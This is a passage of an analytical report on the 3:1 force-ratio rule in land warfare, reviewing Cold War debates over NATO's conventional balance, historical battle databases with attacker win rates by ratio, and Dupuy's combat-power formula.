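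Epstein's 1985 version already simulated ground-attack aircraft. Lussier added reinforcements, weapons for striking Pact units before they reached the front, and loss rates that can vary over the course of the war. Lussier's exchange rate depends on the force ratio, and for ratios of up to about 5:1 the formula is ρ = 3 − 0.5 × A/D. At 1:1 the attacker loses 2.5 units for each defending unit, and at 3:1 he loses 1.5. The force ratio stays constant when both sides lose the same fraction of their forces, which happens when ρ equals A/D. Solving 3 − 0.5 × A/D = A/D gives a ratio of 2:1. Ground fighting therefore improves the attacker's ratio every day if he starts above 2:1 and worsens it if he starts below. Epstein had rejected a fixed 3:1 threshold as too crude, but the Budget Office's version of his model has a fixed threshold of 2:1 before aircraft and reinforcements shift it.

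The formula explains much of the results. Lussier simulated Pact attacks on two corps. Against the US V Corps, the ratio was below 1.5:1 on nearly every day after mobilisation, and the corps lost no ground. Against a corps in the north, the ratio worsened steadily and passed 3:1, and the corps gave up a great deal of territory.

Aircraft helped NATO in both places. Lussier assigned 330 NATO ground-attack aircraft to each threatened corps, each flying two missions a day in the first week and destroying an average of half an armoured vehicle per mission. On the first day they would destroy about 320 vehicles, a little under a fifth of an ADE. The Pact's 250 aircraft, each flying one mission that day and destroying fewer vehicles per mission, would destroy about 60.

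The model's weakness is that its user has to supply the inputs, most of which nobody had measured. In the worked example, raising the exchange rate from 1.5 to 3 halves the defender's first-day losses to 6 per cent and cuts his second-day withdrawal from 1.5 kilometres to about 200 metres. An analyst can turn a collapse into a firm defence by changing one number, and Christopher Lawrence's search for a pattern in casualty ratios suggests that the record of past battles doesn't show which number is right. Lussier warned that neither static nor dynamic methods could predict a winner. The model is more useful for showing what follows from an assumption, such as how much time a retreat gains, than for deciding whether the defence would hold.

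### Mearsheimer's reply and the other critics

In *Assessing the Conventional Balance* (1989), Mearsheimer replied that some of Epstein's figures for the nine battles were wrong and that Epstein had ignored surprise and differences in quality between the armies. A win at 2:1 against badly trained troops caught off guard does not refute a rule about equal opponents. Mearsheimer defended the use of ADEs for Central Europe, arguing that soldiers on the two sides had roughly equal fighting skills. He wrote that analysts should adjust the scores elsewhere.

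Epstein answered that Mearsheimer did not say how to make the adjustment. This objection is strong, because an analyst who may raise or lower a side's score after he knows who won can make almost any battle fit the rule. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* took a position between the two. It concluded that Mearsheimer had shown the nine battles did not clearly refute the rule, but that his defence made force ratios look less important because it relied so heavily on skill and surprise to explain the outcomes.

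Barry Posen, another political scientist, argued in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984) that NATO spent much more than the Pact on mechanics, supply and command, and that this spending must add some fighting power or else be wasted. He therefore multiplied NATO's scores by 1.5, which by itself turns a Pact lead of 1.5:1 into parity. He also calculated that in five weeks NATO's aircraft could destroy nine Pact ADEs while Pact aircraft destroyed four of NATO's. He used the 3:1 figure only to check whether his assumptions were plausible. In his model the user chooses the loss rates and how fast the front moves, while Epstein's equations produce them. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* describes Posen's claims for his results as more modest than Epstein's.

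The strategist Eliot Cohen argued in 1988 that the optimists paid too little attention to how Soviet commanders planned to fight. Thomson (1988), writing at RAND, took the pessimistic view in *An Unfavorable Situation*. He complained that saying the balance was "better than other people think" had no analytical content.

In a 1989 survey, Stephen Biddle found that writers on war had produced little theory clear enough to test, and he picked out several ideas worth developing. One is that attackers do better as the force ratio rises. Another is that they do better as the force-to-space ratio falls, because a thin defence leaves gaps. A third is that a deep defence that counterattacks is harder to break through than a shallow, passive one. Two defenders with the same 1:3 ratio could therefore do very differently.

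### What the rule implies for a whole front

The 3:1 rule describes one point of attack, but planners have to decide how large an army to keep for a whole front. They can calculate that size from the rule with simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how quickly the defender can move.

Let the defender have D units spread evenly over N sectors, so each sector has D/N. The attacker masses all of his A units against one sector, and the defender does not know beforehand which one. Assume that a defence holds as long as the local ratio is no worse than 3:1. If no reserves arrive in time, the defence holds when

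A ÷ (D/N) ≤ 3, which means D/A ≥ N/3.

If every defending unit on the front reaches the threatened sector in time, all of D faces all of A, and the defence holds when A/D ≤ 3. With nine sectors, the defender needs three times the attacker's strength if he cannot move his troops, but only a third of it if he can move them all in time. In general, the two requirements differ by a factor of N, the number of sectors.

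Real defenders fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of the troops in the other sectors who arrive in time. The defender then has D × [1/N + m(1 − 1/N)] at the point of attack, and he needs D/A to be at least one third divided by the expression in square brackets. For nine sectors the requirement falls steeply at first:

| Share of troops from other sectors who arrive in time | Strength the defender needs, relative to the attacker |
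|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.33 |

Quickly moving a quarter of the troops from the other eight sectors to the one under attack strengthens it as much as tripling the whole army would. This is why the debate about Central Europe kept returning to warning time, roads and reserves. The defender must also recognise the main attack, because if he strips eight sectors to meet a feint in the ninth, he leaves them open to the real one.

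The number three in the formula can change. The Command and General Staff College taught that a defender outnumbered 3:1 has only about an even chance, so a commander who wants better odds might plan on 2:1. The two limits then become N/2 and 1/2, or 4.5 and 0.5 for nine sectors.

A cap on how much force fits into a sector lowers the upper limit on what the defender needs. Suppose the attacker has 90 units on a front of nine sectors, but only 30 can fight in one sector at once. Each defending sector then needs 10 units instead of 30, so the total requirement falls from 270 units, three times the attacker's strength, to 90, which equals it. If only 20 fit, the defender needs 60. If only 10 fit, the attacker has to spread its 90 units evenly over the front, and 30 defenders are enough without reserves. The general condition is D/A ≥ (N/3) × (C/A), where D and A are the defender's and attacker's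 total strength, N is the number of sectors, and C is the cap, as long as C is between A/N and A.

The cap limits only how many attackers can fight at one time. When the first 30 are worn out, another 30 can replace them, so the defender must either wear the attackers down faster than they wear him down or bring up reserves. Mearsheimer therefore needed both of his steps, because the ground limits the first attack and reinforcements deal with the later ones.

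Lussier's figures allow a rough test on the real front. Sixty days after mobilisation, in the middle case, the Pact would have 21 ADEs against each of two northern corps, 15 against the US V Corps, and 3 against each of the other five, a total of 72 against NATO's 49 at most. If NATO knew this plan in advance, it could hold every sector at 3:1 with 7 ADEs in each of the two northern sectors, 5 in V Corps's and 1 in each of the others. That comes to 24, about half of what it had. If it did not know which sectors the Pact would choose, and could not move troops between them, it would need 7 in every sector, or 56. On these numbers NATO could hold, but only if a modest part of its force reached the right sector in time.

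The same arithmetic shows why the force-to-space ratio matters separately from the force ratio. Suppose 90 attacking units face 90 defending units across nine sectors, with a cap of 30 per sector. The defender has 10 units in each sector, so the worst local ratio is 3:1. If an arms control treaty halves both sides to 45, the theatre ratio is still 1:1, but each sector has only 5 defending units. The attacker can still put 30 units into one sector, so the worst local ratio doubles to 6:1.

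This became a practical matter when the Berlin Wall opened and both alliances began to plan large reductions. In *Conventional Force Reductions*, Epstein (1990) used his dynamic model to argue that NATO's security would improve at each stage, even if both sides later cut to equal forces half the size that the first treaty allowed. The Pact started with a clear advantage, so the cuts would remove that advantage as well as thin the line. The force ratio alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger, because that depends on how many reserves the thinner defence can move.

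### Rule, data and politics

Mearsheimer and Epstein's dispute over the rule itself was narrow. They disagreed about whether an attacker needs a local 3:1 advantage to break through, and the evidence they exchanged could not settle it. Epstein's nine battles counted against the strict version of the rule, and Mearsheimer defended the rule by adding conditions that nobody had defined precisely. Their disagreement over method was more substantial, because a single ratio leaves out time, losses and movement. But Epstein's equations moved the uncertainty into ρ and the thresholds, whose values were no better established than the rule.

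The arithmetic of the eight sectors also suggests that the exact ratio in the rule was not decisive. If defenders hold only up to 2.5:1, NATO needs 29 ADEs with perfect knowledge and 67 with none, instead of 24 and 56. NATO's 49 ADEs still fall between the two figures, and the result still depends on how fast reserves can move.

The disputes over warning time, the supply of tank rounds, the worth of a Soviet division and the share of aircraft available for ground attack were about facts, and White's documents show that classified files at the time contained answers to some of them. The scoring of divisions was especially influential. Until the mid-1960s, according to *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, the United States wrongly assumed that Pact divisions were equal to NATO's. Faced with a reported 175 of them, officials considered the position hopeless and neglected even cheap preparations.

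The remaining disagreements were over political questions, such as whether France would fight, whether Polish units would guard Soviet supply lines, and whether NATO governments would mobilise at once or spend a week hoping for a diplomatic solution. In Lussier's three cases, these choices and the speed of Soviet mobilisation moved the ratio from below 1:1 to as much as 3.7:1. Adding a US division, at a cost of about 41 billion dollars through 2008, improved the ratio by only 2 per cent. Official American assessments also tended to be more pessimistic than those of outside scholars, though they were not necessarily wrong.

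*Setting Conventional Force Requirements* concluded that neither static nor dynamic methods could show definitively how much force NATO needed, and that the uncertainty might be useful because a Soviet general who could not be sure of winning had a reason not to attack. This reasoning applies to a government weighing a planned attack. The political scientist Richard Betts pointed out that the perceived dangers of peace also matter, and that the Soviet Union might have attacked out of fear, for example if its East European allies were collapsing while NATO mobilised. In that case, a better force ratio for NATO could have made an attack more likely.

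## How often attackers won at each ratio

Mearsheimer and Epstein could not settle the 3:1 rule with nine battles, so they also argued over a collection of 601 battles and engagements fought between 1600 and 1973. Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) finished compiling it in September 1984 for the US Army Concepts Analysis Agency, which wanted historical figures for its war games and studies.

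### How HERO recorded a battle

For each battle, HERO's researchers filled in seven tables with almost 90 entries in all, including the commanders, the width of the front, the weather, each side's strength and losses, and the winner. They recorded Gettysburg, for example, as an attack by 75,054 Confederates on 83,289 Union soldiers, a ratio of 0.9:1.

Helmbold and Khan's *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (1986) described the agency's first attempt to analyse the tables by computer. They sorted the entries by how far careful observers could agree on them. Observers with good reports can agree on strengths and losses. Agreeing on the winner is harder, because that entry records an overall impression. The entries for leadership, morale and the factors that decided the battle are "frankly judgmental".

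The collection consists mainly of short land battles in Europe and North America in which a division or corps attacked. It leaves out sieges of heavily fortified positions and includes no battles from Korea, Algeria or Vietnam.

While typing in the tables, the agency's staff logged more than 400 problems. For the final phase on Iwo Jima, HERO gave 32,000 attackers and 2,685 defenders, a ratio of 12:1, on a front of 1.8 kilometres. The staff asked whether so many attackers could have fought in so small a space. One entry listed the Russian offensive of 1916 under General Brusilov as a stalemate, and another listed it as a victory for the attacker. Sixteen battles lacked a figure for strength or losses.

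The agency paid HERO to repair the data. Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986), a team that included Dupuy, worked through nine tasks in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)*. Two of the tasks affect any test of the 3:1 rule. The team had to establish whether "strength" meant the number at the start, the average or the total, and whether HERO had recorded a victory for a clear-cut result or for accomplishing a mission.

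Either choice can change how a battle is recorded. For example, defenders who follow orders to hold for two days and then withdraw win if judged by mission but lose if judged by ground. The team resolved many such questions, but it ran out of money and time with about 200 known inconsistencies left in the volumes on twentieth-century wars.

### Dupuy's defence of his data

Epstein cited Dupuy's research as evidence against the 3:1 rule. According to The Dupuy Institute, Mearsheimer responded by questioning both Dupuy's data and his conclusions. Dupuy defended his research in "Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule" (1989) and pointed to errors in Mearsheimer's claims. The editors of *International Security* then closed the debate.

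The agency's list of problems shows that doubts about the data were reasonable. But such errors do little to support the strict form of the rule, under which no attacker wins below 3:1. Helmbold and Khan counted 290 attacker victories below that ratio, and HERO would have to be wrong about all of them for the strict rule to hold. Random errors in strength would also put some battles in the wrong ratio group, making the groups look more alike than they are and understating the value of greater numbers.

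The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and the 3-1 Rule* (2016) quotes Dupuy's 1979 book, in which he asked whether the ratio was one of men, weapons, firepower or something else. He thought the rule had some limited use for planners as a count of troops but was useless for analysis. In a later book he estimated that the attacker in an average modern battle has about twice the defender's numbers, because the attacker chooses the time and place. His reasons why a commander might attack with less than 3:1 include confidence in better troops and surprise, which he estimated multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5.

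With a surprise factor of 2, an attacker who outnumbers the defender 1.5:1 has an effective advantage of 3:1. A victory at 1.5:1 is therefore compatible with a 3:1 rule about effective strength. But Epstein's complaint about Mearsheimer's adjustments for troop quality applies here too, because an analyst can choose the surprise factor to suit the result. A count of soldiers is cruder but avoids this problem.

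### The win rates

Christopher Lawrence has since published win rates from two databases at the Dupuy Institute. One holds 243 battles from 1600 to 1900. Nearly all were field battles, and only 40 lasted longer than a day. The other covers division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991. The force ratio and outcome are known for 672 of them, and the last column below leaves out the 102 that the institute classed as "limited action", "limited attack" or "other". Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the number of battles in brackets.

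| Attacker : defender | 243 battles, 1600–1900 | The 49 of these from the US Civil War | 672 engagements, 1904–1991 | 570 engagements, without limited attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.50 | 54% (13) | 0% (3) | 18% (11) | 20% (10) |
| 0.50–0.99 | 54% (81) | 18% (11) | 42% (77) | 52% (62) |
| 1.00–1.49 | 56% (71) | 36% (14) | 55% (150) | 62% (133) |
| 1.50–1.99 | 63% (38) | 25% (12) | 59% (123) | 66% (108) |
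| 2.00–2.49 | 50% (16) | 50% (6) | 71% (56) | 80% (49) |
| 2.50–2.99 | 57% (7) | none | 83% (53) | 83% (48) |
| 3.00–3.49 | 100% (5) | 100% (1) | 69% (48) | 70% (40) |
| 3.50–3.99 | 0% (2) | none | 77% (30) | 76% (29) |
| 4.00–5.99 | 75% (4) | 100% (1) | 65% (66) | 73% (55) |
| 6.00 and over | 67% (6) | 100% (1) | 95% (39) | 94% (36) |

The published rows cover only 653 of the 672 engagements. The other 19 come from the Second World War and probably had ratios above 18:1.

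In the modern engagements, the attacker's success rate rose with the force ratio up to about 2.5:1, levelled off with no jump at 3:1, and rose again only above 6:1. Attackers won about 39 per cent of the time when outnumbered, 57 per cent between 1:1 and 2:1, 77 per cent between 2:1 and 3:1, and 74 per cent at 3:1 or more. Increasing the ratio from about 1.25:1 to 2.25:1 raised the success rate by 16 points, but increasing it further to 3.25:1 added nothing.

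The older battles show hardly any link between force ratio and victory. Attackers with less than half the defender's numbers won 7 of 13 battles, about the same share as attackers with equal numbers. Clausewitz, whom Helmbold and Khan quote, thought even the most talented general would find it very difficult to defeat an opponent twice his strength. Lawrence, in the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900*, attributes the battle results to the selection of battles, the lack of regular trained armies, and commanders who attacked because better morale, training or position outweighed their lack of numbers.

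The Civil War battles are the exception. Attackers won 2 of 14 when they had fewer troops, 8 of 26 between 1:1 and 2:1, and 6 of 9 at 2:1 or more. In the other 194 battles, attackers won 61, 67 and 58 per cent at the same ratios, so numbers made almost no visible difference. Lawrence calls the Civil War a very good test case because the two armies were so alike. Most of the senior officers had trained at West Point, and both sides had the same muskets and artillery, so few other advantages could hide the effect of numbers. The sample is small, though, and only three of the 49 attackers had 3:1 or more, all of whom won.

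### Why the success rate dips above 3:1

Attackers in the 672 engagements won 83 per cent of the time at force ratios of 2.50–2.99 to 1, but only 69 per cent of the time at 3.00–3.49 to 1. The drop is unlikely to mean that extra troops reduced an attacker's chance of winning.

The way the database counts probing attacks is part of the explanation. A division with four times the defender's strength may send forward a single battalion to see how the defender reacts. If the battalion fails, the database records a defeat at 4:1, although most of the attackers never fought. Lawrence therefore removed the 102 limited engagements, which raised the attackers' success rate from 65 to 73 per cent at ratios of 4.06–5.87 but barely changed it at 3.00–3.49.

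The kind of army on the attack explains most of the remaining dip. Forty-one of the 48 engagements at 3.00–3.49 come from the Second World War, and attackers won 31 of them. They won only two of the other seven, which were two defeats in Arab-Israeli wars, a victory and a defeat (the Iraqi attack at Khafji) in the Gulf War of 1991, and a victory and two draws from the early twentieth century. The attacker gained ground in both draws, at Bazentin Ridge on the Somme and in the first Dardanelles landing. Without these seven and the limited attacks, attackers won 26 of 33 engagements at 3.00–3.49, or 79 per cent. The comparable figure for 2.52–2.99 is 32 of 39, or 82 per cent, so one more victory in the higher group would have closed the gap.

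Removing the limited attacks matters more at low ratios than at high ones. It raises the success rate from 42 to 52 per cent at 0.50–0.99 and from 55 to 62 per cent at 1.00–1.49. Attackers won at most three of the 48 limited engagements below 2:1, but some of these may have been labelled limited because they failed. A commander may call off an attack that stalls in the first hour, which makes it look like a probe. If some of the 48 were serious attacks that failed early, the trimmed column overstates how often attackers won at low ratios. The true rates probably lie between the last two columns.

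### Similar and dissimilar armies

Lawrence separates out two groups of engagements for which he can compare the armies' competence. In 116 engagements in France and Germany in 1944, American and British troops fought Germans of roughly equal competence. In 73 engagements around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, Germans and Soviets attacked each other, and the German units were much more competent. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the number of attacks in brackets.

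| Attacker | About 1:1 or less | About 1.2:1 to 1.9:1 | Above about 1.9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side in the west, 1944 | 0% (5) | 79% (48) | 97% (63) |
| Germans against Soviets, 1943 | 80% (5) | 94% (17) | 100% (21) |
| Soviets against Germans, 1943 | 30% (10) | about 50% (11) | 56% (9) |

When the two sides were about equal in number, the Germans won four out of five of their attacks and the Soviets won three out of ten. Soviet attackers who outnumbered the defenders by between 1.9:1 and 2.9:1 did worse than German attackers with no advantage in numbers. Lawrence estimates that, unit for unit, the Germans were two or three times better than their opponents.

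The western engagements come closest to the popular form of the 3:1 rule, in which enough numbers guarantee success. None of the 42 attacks at 2.71:1 or more failed. But attackers with between 1.95:1 and 2.56:1 won 90 per cent of the time, so they usually needed less than 3:1. The success rate also rises much faster with the force ratio here than in the pooled table, which suggests that pooling different armies hides some of the advantage of numbers. However, the Allies probably made most of the attacks at high ratios, and they also had far more aircraft, so air power may explain part of the apparent effect of numbers in this campaign.

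In the Arab-Israeli wars, attackers won more often at low force ratios than at high ones. They won 22 of 28 engagements below 1.5:1, but only 3 of 11 between 3:1 and 6:1. This is because the more capable army attacked with small forces and usually won, while the attackers with many more troops were mostly the less capable armies. Israel made 16 of the 17 attacks in which the attacker had fewer troops than the defender. Iraq made the other, at Tel el Hara in October 1973, and lost badly. The less capable army also did worse when attacking in the Gulf War, where Iraq made all four of the attacks that failed.

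Pooled tables therefore mix the effect of the ratio with the effect of who was attacking. The 55 per cent win rate at ratios of 1.00–1.49 averages armies that could expect to win at even odds with armies that could not, so it is a poor estimate for either group.

### The Army's CHASE study

Helmbold and Khan's report was part of the Combat History Analysis Study Effort, or CHASE, which the Concepts Analysis Agency began in 1984 to search battle records for quantitative patterns. Helmbold and Khan had strengths and outcomes for 598 of HERO's 601 battles.

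| Attacker : defender | Attacker won | Draw | Defender won | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1:3 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 5 |
| 1:3 to 2:3 | 47% | 2% | 51% | 45 |
| 2:3 to 3:2 | 58% | 7% | 36% | 246 |
| 3:2 to 3:1 | 63% | 6% | 31% | 196 |
| Over 3:1 | 74% | 5% | 22% | 106 |

Attackers won 61.5 per cent of all the battles. Helmbold and Khan conclude that a ratio of 3:1 raises an attacker's chance of winning from about 62 to about 74 per cent, which they call worthwhile but "far from assuring a victory". The 62 per cent includes the attacks above 3:1, and without them it falls to 59 per cent.

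A statistical test gave a significance level of about 4 per cent, meaning that if the force ratio had no bearing on who won, differences as large as these would turn up in about 4 collections out of 100. But the test treats each battle as independent, and many of HERO's entries are successive fights over the same ground. The list has four engagements for North Wood, where Americans fought in 1918, and four for Kochi Ridge on Okinawa. In each place the same forces fought repeatedly under similar conditions, so the collection provides less evidence than 598 independent battles would, and the true significance level is weaker than 4 per cent.

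The share of battles that attackers won ranged from 75 per cent in the seventeenth century to 52 per cent between 1850 and 1899, but Helmbold and Khan found the evidence for a real change over time too slight to rely on. Dupuy's account of how battles begin could explain why the rate stayed at roughly 60 per cent over four centuries in which weapons changed enormously. A general attacks when he thinks he can win, and the defender stays when he thinks he can hold. Both judge by the weapons of their own time, so new weapons affect which battles take place more than how often the attacker wins.

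### Losses as a measure of victory

Helmbold and Khan compared the force ratio with five other measures to see which was most closely associated with victory. It came close to the bottom. The two best were the fractional exchange ratio, which is the share of his force that the attacker loses divided by the share that the defender loses, and a measure that they called the defender's advantage. They derived the advantage from Lanchester's square law by letting the soldiers on the two sides differ in effectiveness. Let a and d be the fractions of the attacking and defending forces that survive the battle. The law then gives

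advantage = ½ × ln[(1 − a²) ÷ (1 − d²)].

A positive value favours the defender and a negative value the attacker. If the attacker loses 10 per cent and the defender 20 per cent, then a is 0.9 and d is 0.8. The result is ½ × ln(0.19 ÷ 0.36), or about −0.32, which favours the attacker, as does the fractional exchange ratio of 0.5.

Neither measure can replace the force ratio for a staff planning an attack, because nobody knows the losses until the battle is over. Losses also depend partly on who wins, since beaten troops often suffer more of them while they retreat. Helmbold and Khan recommended the two measures for comparing forces and tactics in simulations, where the computer calculates the losses. Their finding is weaker evidence about force ratios than it first appears, because a number taken after a battle will nearly always match the outcome better than one taken beforehand.

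The advantage was also much less closely related to victory in some battles of the Second World War and later wars. Helmbold and Khan's leading explanation was faulty data for several of those battles. Most of the Dupuy Institute's modern cases come from these wars.

War games of the time commonly ended a battle when one side's losses reached a fixed fraction of its force. Helmbold and Khan tested a rule of this kind against HERO's data and found that it did not fit. This casts some doubt on models in which a side changes its behaviour once losses pass a threshold, but the test does not apply directly to Epstein's model, which uses daily loss rates rather than total losses.

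### The postgraduate theses

Two officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California later used an enlarged version of the Army's data, with 660 battles up to 1982. Yigit divided 552 of them into 17 campaigns, from the Thirty Years War to the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and looked at the force ratio within each. This is a sensible way to reduce the problem of pooling, because armies in one campaign resemble each other more than armies from different centuries do. He found that the attacker's chance of winning generally rose with the ratio, with some differences between campaigns. He concluded that the ratio was useful as a rough measure for planning a campaign but less reliable for forecasting a battle. Grouping by campaign does not remove differences between opponents, such as the Germans and Soviets or the Israelis and Egyptians.

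Yigit also reviewed studies that tested Lanchester's equations on daily records from the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the Battle of Kursk. Researchers disagreed about which version fitted best, and a thesis by Turker found that many versions fitted about equally well and that none of the basic ones fitted very well. This work therefore gives little support to claims about losses at 3:1 that depend on the square law, such as the Army's 1958 rule for umpires.

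Coban (2001), in *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees*, looked for the factors that best separate victories from defeats. A classification tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the force ratio was above a certain value or whether the attacker had better leaders. The computer finds the question that best divides the battles into wins and losses, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Coban tested the finished trees on battles he had left out of the search.

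Trees that used only objective entries, such as force ratio and the ratios of tanks and artillery, could not explain the outcomes. Trees that also used the judgements did better, and the best one classified 79 per cent of the test battles correctly. Leadership mattered most for several hundred years, while air sorties, tanks and intelligence mattered more in the twentieth century. Attackers won about 61 per cent of HERO's battles, so 79 per cent is an improvement on always predicting an attacker victory, but it is not accurate enough to predict results reliably.

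Even this improvement is partly suspect, because HERO's researchers knew who had won when they rated leadership. A historian who knows that Lee beat Hooker at Chancellorsville can easily judge that Lee led better. If the results influenced the ratings, a tree that uses leadership to predict victory is partly predicting the result from the result itself. Hindsight doesn't bias the force ratios in this way, so the comparison favors leadership. Leadership surely affects battles, but Coban's trees cannot measure how much.

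### What the record can refute

These studies are not fully independent, because some of their data overlap. The Dupuy Institute's 1943 and 1944 engagements are subsets of its division-level database, and the Civil War battles are a subset of the 243. The Army's data also overlap with the institute's. The three defeats that Lawrence reports between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1 before 1900 (Buena Vista in 1847, Inkerman in 1854 and Belfort in 1871) are all on HERO's list. Attackers at 3:1 or more won 74 per cent of the time in both CHASE and the 672 engagements, but the two figures come partly from the same body of research.

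The compilers' choice of battles also limits how far the results generalise. Of the 672 modern engagements, 576 come from the Second World War, and only ten of those took place before 1943. The German victories of 1939 to 1942, many of them against larger or equal forces, are almost absent. Lawrence thinks a diligent effort could assemble thousands of engagements from the two world wars.

Despite these limits, the data are enough to reject some forms of the 3:1 rule. Attackers do not need 3:1 to win, because about two thirds of their victories in the 672 engagements came at lower ratios. The ratio also does not guarantee victory, since about a quarter of the attacks at 3:1 or above did not succeed. Helmbold and Khan came to the same conclusion in 1986, calling the ratio "neither necessary nor sufficient".

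These figures also show no clear threshold at 3:1, though commanders' choices about when to attack and with how many troops make the shape of the curve uncertain. Those choices probably flatten the curve, so additional troops likely help more than the pooled table suggests and may keep helping beyond 2.5:1. The choices could also blur a real threshold. But in the western engagements of 1944, where the armies were similar and the relation between force ratio and success is strong, the success rate rises most steeply below 2:1.

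Rows with only a few battles are unreliable on their own. In the battles before 1900, attackers won five out of five at 3.00–3.43 and none out of two at 3.75–3.76. Even the five wins are weak evidence, because an attacker with a 75 per cent chance of winning each battle would win five in a row about one time in four.

Mearsheimer's version of the rule, which concerns breakthroughs, remains largely untested because the win rates count any kind of victory, including an attack that takes a hill and stops there. HERO also recorded how the fighting ended and how far the attacker advanced each day, so a researcher could identify the breakthroughs and calculate how often they occurred at each ratio. The sample would be smaller, and the researcher would first have to define a breakthrough without looking at the ratios.

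Attackers won 33 of the 48 engagements at ratios of 3.00–3.49, which is evidence against the claim in the Army's manuals that defenders have at least an even chance at 3:1. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 per cent, but even the low end is slightly above an even chance. Adding the engagements at 2.50–2.99 gives 77 attacker victories in 101, and a plausible range of 67 to 83 per cent. These figures already count draws as successful defences.

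Selection also gives a defending staff no reason to trust the 3:1 rule. That staff wants to know how often defenders hold once an enemy with 3:1 has decided to attack, and the record consists of those cases. If anything, the record overstates defenders' chances, because some who thought their position hopeless will have withdrawn before a battle began. An attacking staff has to be more careful. Its enemy may be unusually strong, or its orders may come from a headquarters that has not considered the ground, so its chance of winning at 3:1 may be lower than the historical 69 per cent.

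The Army's claim could still be right, for two reasons. The 1991 text refers to three times the defender's "equivalent strength", which might mean fighting power, while HERO's ratios count people. The text also covers only the first placement of units, while a database entry may use the total strength over the whole battle. A battalion that starts at 1:3 and holds after two more battalions join it could appear in the database as a successful defence at 1:1.

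Because of these differences, the win rates do not strictly disprove the manual's sentence. But the Army presented it as a fact of history, and the win rates remove that reason to believe it. Soviet attackers at Kharkov and Kursk came closest to the claimed odds, winning 56 per cent of the time at ratios between 1.9:1 and 2.9:1 against a much better army. Lawrence writes that he has seen no historical evidence for the Army's version in more than three decades of this work.

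## How troop quality, terrain and weapons change the ratio

Troop numbers alone cannot explain why German attackers did so much better than Soviet ones at Kharkov and Kursk. Writers on combat therefore adjust the numbers for troop quality, terrain and weapons, but they disagree about how large the adjustments should be and whether anyone can know them before the battle.

### Dupuy's combat-power formula

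Trevor Dupuy multiplied the adjustments together. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019) gives the formula he used in the Quantified Judgement Model, which he developed in the 1970s:

P = S × V × CEV

- P is a force's combat power.
- S is its strength, with each weapon weighted by its lethality score.
- V stands for the circumstances of the battle. Lawrence, in *Combat Power vs Combat Power*, lists terrain, weather, season, air superiority, mobility, vulnerability, surprise and posture (whether the force is attacking or defending, and how well it has dug in).
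- CEV, the combat effectiveness value, stands for human factors such as leadership, training and morale.

Dupuy's full list had 73 variables. One is surprise, which the analyst rates as complete, substantial or minor. According to the Dupuy Institute, the effect of surprise lasts three days and shrinks by a third each day.

In the invented battle from the start of this report, 9,000 attackers strike a sector held by 3,000 defenders. Suppose both sides have the same weapons, so that S equals the number of people. Suppose also that prepared positions multiply the defenders' strength by 1.5, that rough ground multiplies it by 1.3, and that the defending troops are 1.6 times as effective as the attackers. These three values are also invented. Under the formula, the defenders' combat power is 3,000 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.6 = 9,360, slightly more than the attackers' 9,000, although the attackers outnumber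 them 3:1.

If surprise doubles the attackers' strength, the result changes again. The table ignores losses and assumes that the 3,000 defenders who arrive by evening can use the same prepared positions.

| Time | Attackers' combat power | Defenders' combat power |
|---|---|---|
| First morning, without surprise | 9,000 | 9,360 |
| First morning, with surprise | 18,000 | 9,360 |
| First evening, with the defenders' reserves | 18,000 | 18,720 |
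| Second day | 15,000 | 18,720 |
| Third day | 12,000 | 18,720 |

The attackers have one day to break through. For this reason, Dupuy thought a successful defence needs depth and reserves, and he doubted that a defender could just shift troops sideways from other parts of the line. The Dupuy Institute quotes him as saying that the attacker can block such a move, that troops in a firefight are in no state to make it, and that the gap they leave exposes the line to a new attack.

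Three moderate advantages were enough to cancel a 3:1 ratio, because 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.6 = 3.12. Errors in the factors also multiply. If each factor is 10% too high, the true product is 2.34, and the attackers have about 1.3 times the defenders' combat power even without surprise. An analyst can rarely judge the value of a hill or a trench to within 10%.

Some advantages are also hard to express as a multiplier. Dupuy argued that fortifications had never weakened a defence, and that even the lines attackers overcame, such as Israel's Bar Lev Line on the Suez Canal in 1973, had served their purpose by delaying the enemy.

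### Inferring quality from results

Dupuy wrote that "superior combat power always wins". He accepted that outnumbered armies often won, but argued that they had the greater combat power once surprise, terrain, posture and troop quality were counted.

Epstein's objection to Mearsheimer's adjustments for troop quality also applies to the CEV, because the analyst sets it after learning who won. He calculates S × V for both sides and attributes any gap between that result and the outcome to troop quality. The claim that superior combat power always wins is then circular. The CEV also includes the effects of luck and of any other errors, such as a wrong headcount or a bad terrain factor.

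Dupuy's defenders can reply that an army's combat effectiveness value (CEV) comes from many battles and should hold in others. An army that does better than expected from its numbers in twenty engagements, both attacking and defending, is probably not just lucky. If an analyst calculates its CEV from those twenty and uses the same value to predict the next ten, the prediction can fail, so the argument is no longer circular. The Dupuy Institute calls the forecasts it and Dupuy have made "remarkably accurate", but it is judging its own work.

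The institute's data on 137 engagements in the Italian campaign of 1943–45 support the idea of a stable difference in troop quality. In low-odds attacks, the attacker had at most 1.5 times the defender's numbers. The figures in brackets are the numbers of attacks.

| Attacker | Force ratio, all attacks | Attackers lost per defender lost | Force ratio, low-odds attacks | Attackers lost per defender lost |
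|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.80:1 (70) | 2.41 | 1.35:1 (13) | 3.95 |
| British | 3.00:1 (49) | 3.17 | 1.29:1 (7) | 2.20 |
| German | 1.44:1 (18) | 1.14 | 1.02:1 (13) | 0.92 |

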